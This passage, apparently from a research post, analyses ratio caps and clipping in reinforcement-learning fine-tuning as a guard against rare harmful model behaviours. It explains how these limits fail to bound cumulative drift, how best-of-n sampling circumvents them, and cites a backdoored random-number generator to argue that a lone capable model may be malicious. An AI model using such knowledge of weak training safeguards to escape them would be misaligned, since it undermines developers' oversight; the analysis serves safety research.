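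Clipping doesn't cap the total change from the original model, because the comparison policy is updated during training. About 114 successive increases of 20% make a behaviour a billion times as likely. Clipping also applies to each token separately, so if every token in a 400-token reply became 1.2 times as likely in a single update, the whole reply would become e^73 times as likely.

Clipping does not strictly limit the ratio, even within one update. Once a token's ratio reaches 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise the token's probability further, but weight changes made for other tokens can still push the ratio higher.

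A limit on ratios can also obstruct harmless changes to rare tokens. If a rewarded token rises from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000, its ratio is 3 and clipping stops the increase, while a much larger change in probability, from 50% to 59%, stays within the limit. This slows the learning of unusual but useful words and reasoning steps. DAPO, the training method without a KL penalty, raises the upper limit to 1.28 partly to let unlikely tokens increase more.

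This sensitivity to rare tokens is the reason to use a ratio cap for preventing rare disasters, though it is mostly a nuisance for stable training.

### Good rarities and bad ones

The main drawback of a ratio cap is that it limits useful rare outputs as much as harmful ones. Suppose the reference policy solves a difficult problem once in a million attempts. With a cap of 100, the trained policy can solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Making the solution reliable would require a cap of about a million, which would also allow a one-in-a-billion harmful behaviour to reach 0.1%.

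| Reference probability of the useful solution | Cap needed to make it certain | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion harm under that cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 100% |

Ratio caps therefore work well for tasks that the reference policy already performs fairly often, but poorly for the tasks where developers most want reinforcement learning. Sampling more doesn't avoid this problem, because if a developer draws 10,000 replies from a policy with a cap of 100 and keeps the one with the highest reward, the overall cap is a million again. This is safe only if the selection reliably rejects harmful replies.

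Harmless habits can also exceed a cap. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to use British or American spelling for each word where they differ, and a reply contains ten such words. A policy trained to always use British spelling makes the all-British version 1,024 times as likely, which is above a cap of 100 on the whole reply. Real models spell more consistently, but a long reply contains many small choices of tone, layout and wording, and their ratios multiply too.

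He et al. recognise a version of this problem in their own method. Their software treats a large gap between the strong and safe models as a sign of memorised text. But the gap can also mean that the strong model knows an obscure fact that the safe model doesn't, so the method may suppress rare, harmless information.

Kalai and colleagues think any method that relies on agreement will have such losses, because a "lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved. They say it seemed the most elegant design available at the time, but it later turned out to contain a backdoor.

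Developers can reduce the loss of usefulness by improving the reference policy. If they train it on checked solutions until it solves the problem 1% of the time, a cap of 100 allows the success rate to reach 100%. But this training can also make harmful behaviours more common, and the cap does not limit any increase before the new reference is fixed. The developers would have to establish again that the reference policy is safe, including from harmful behaviours too rare to appear in their tests.
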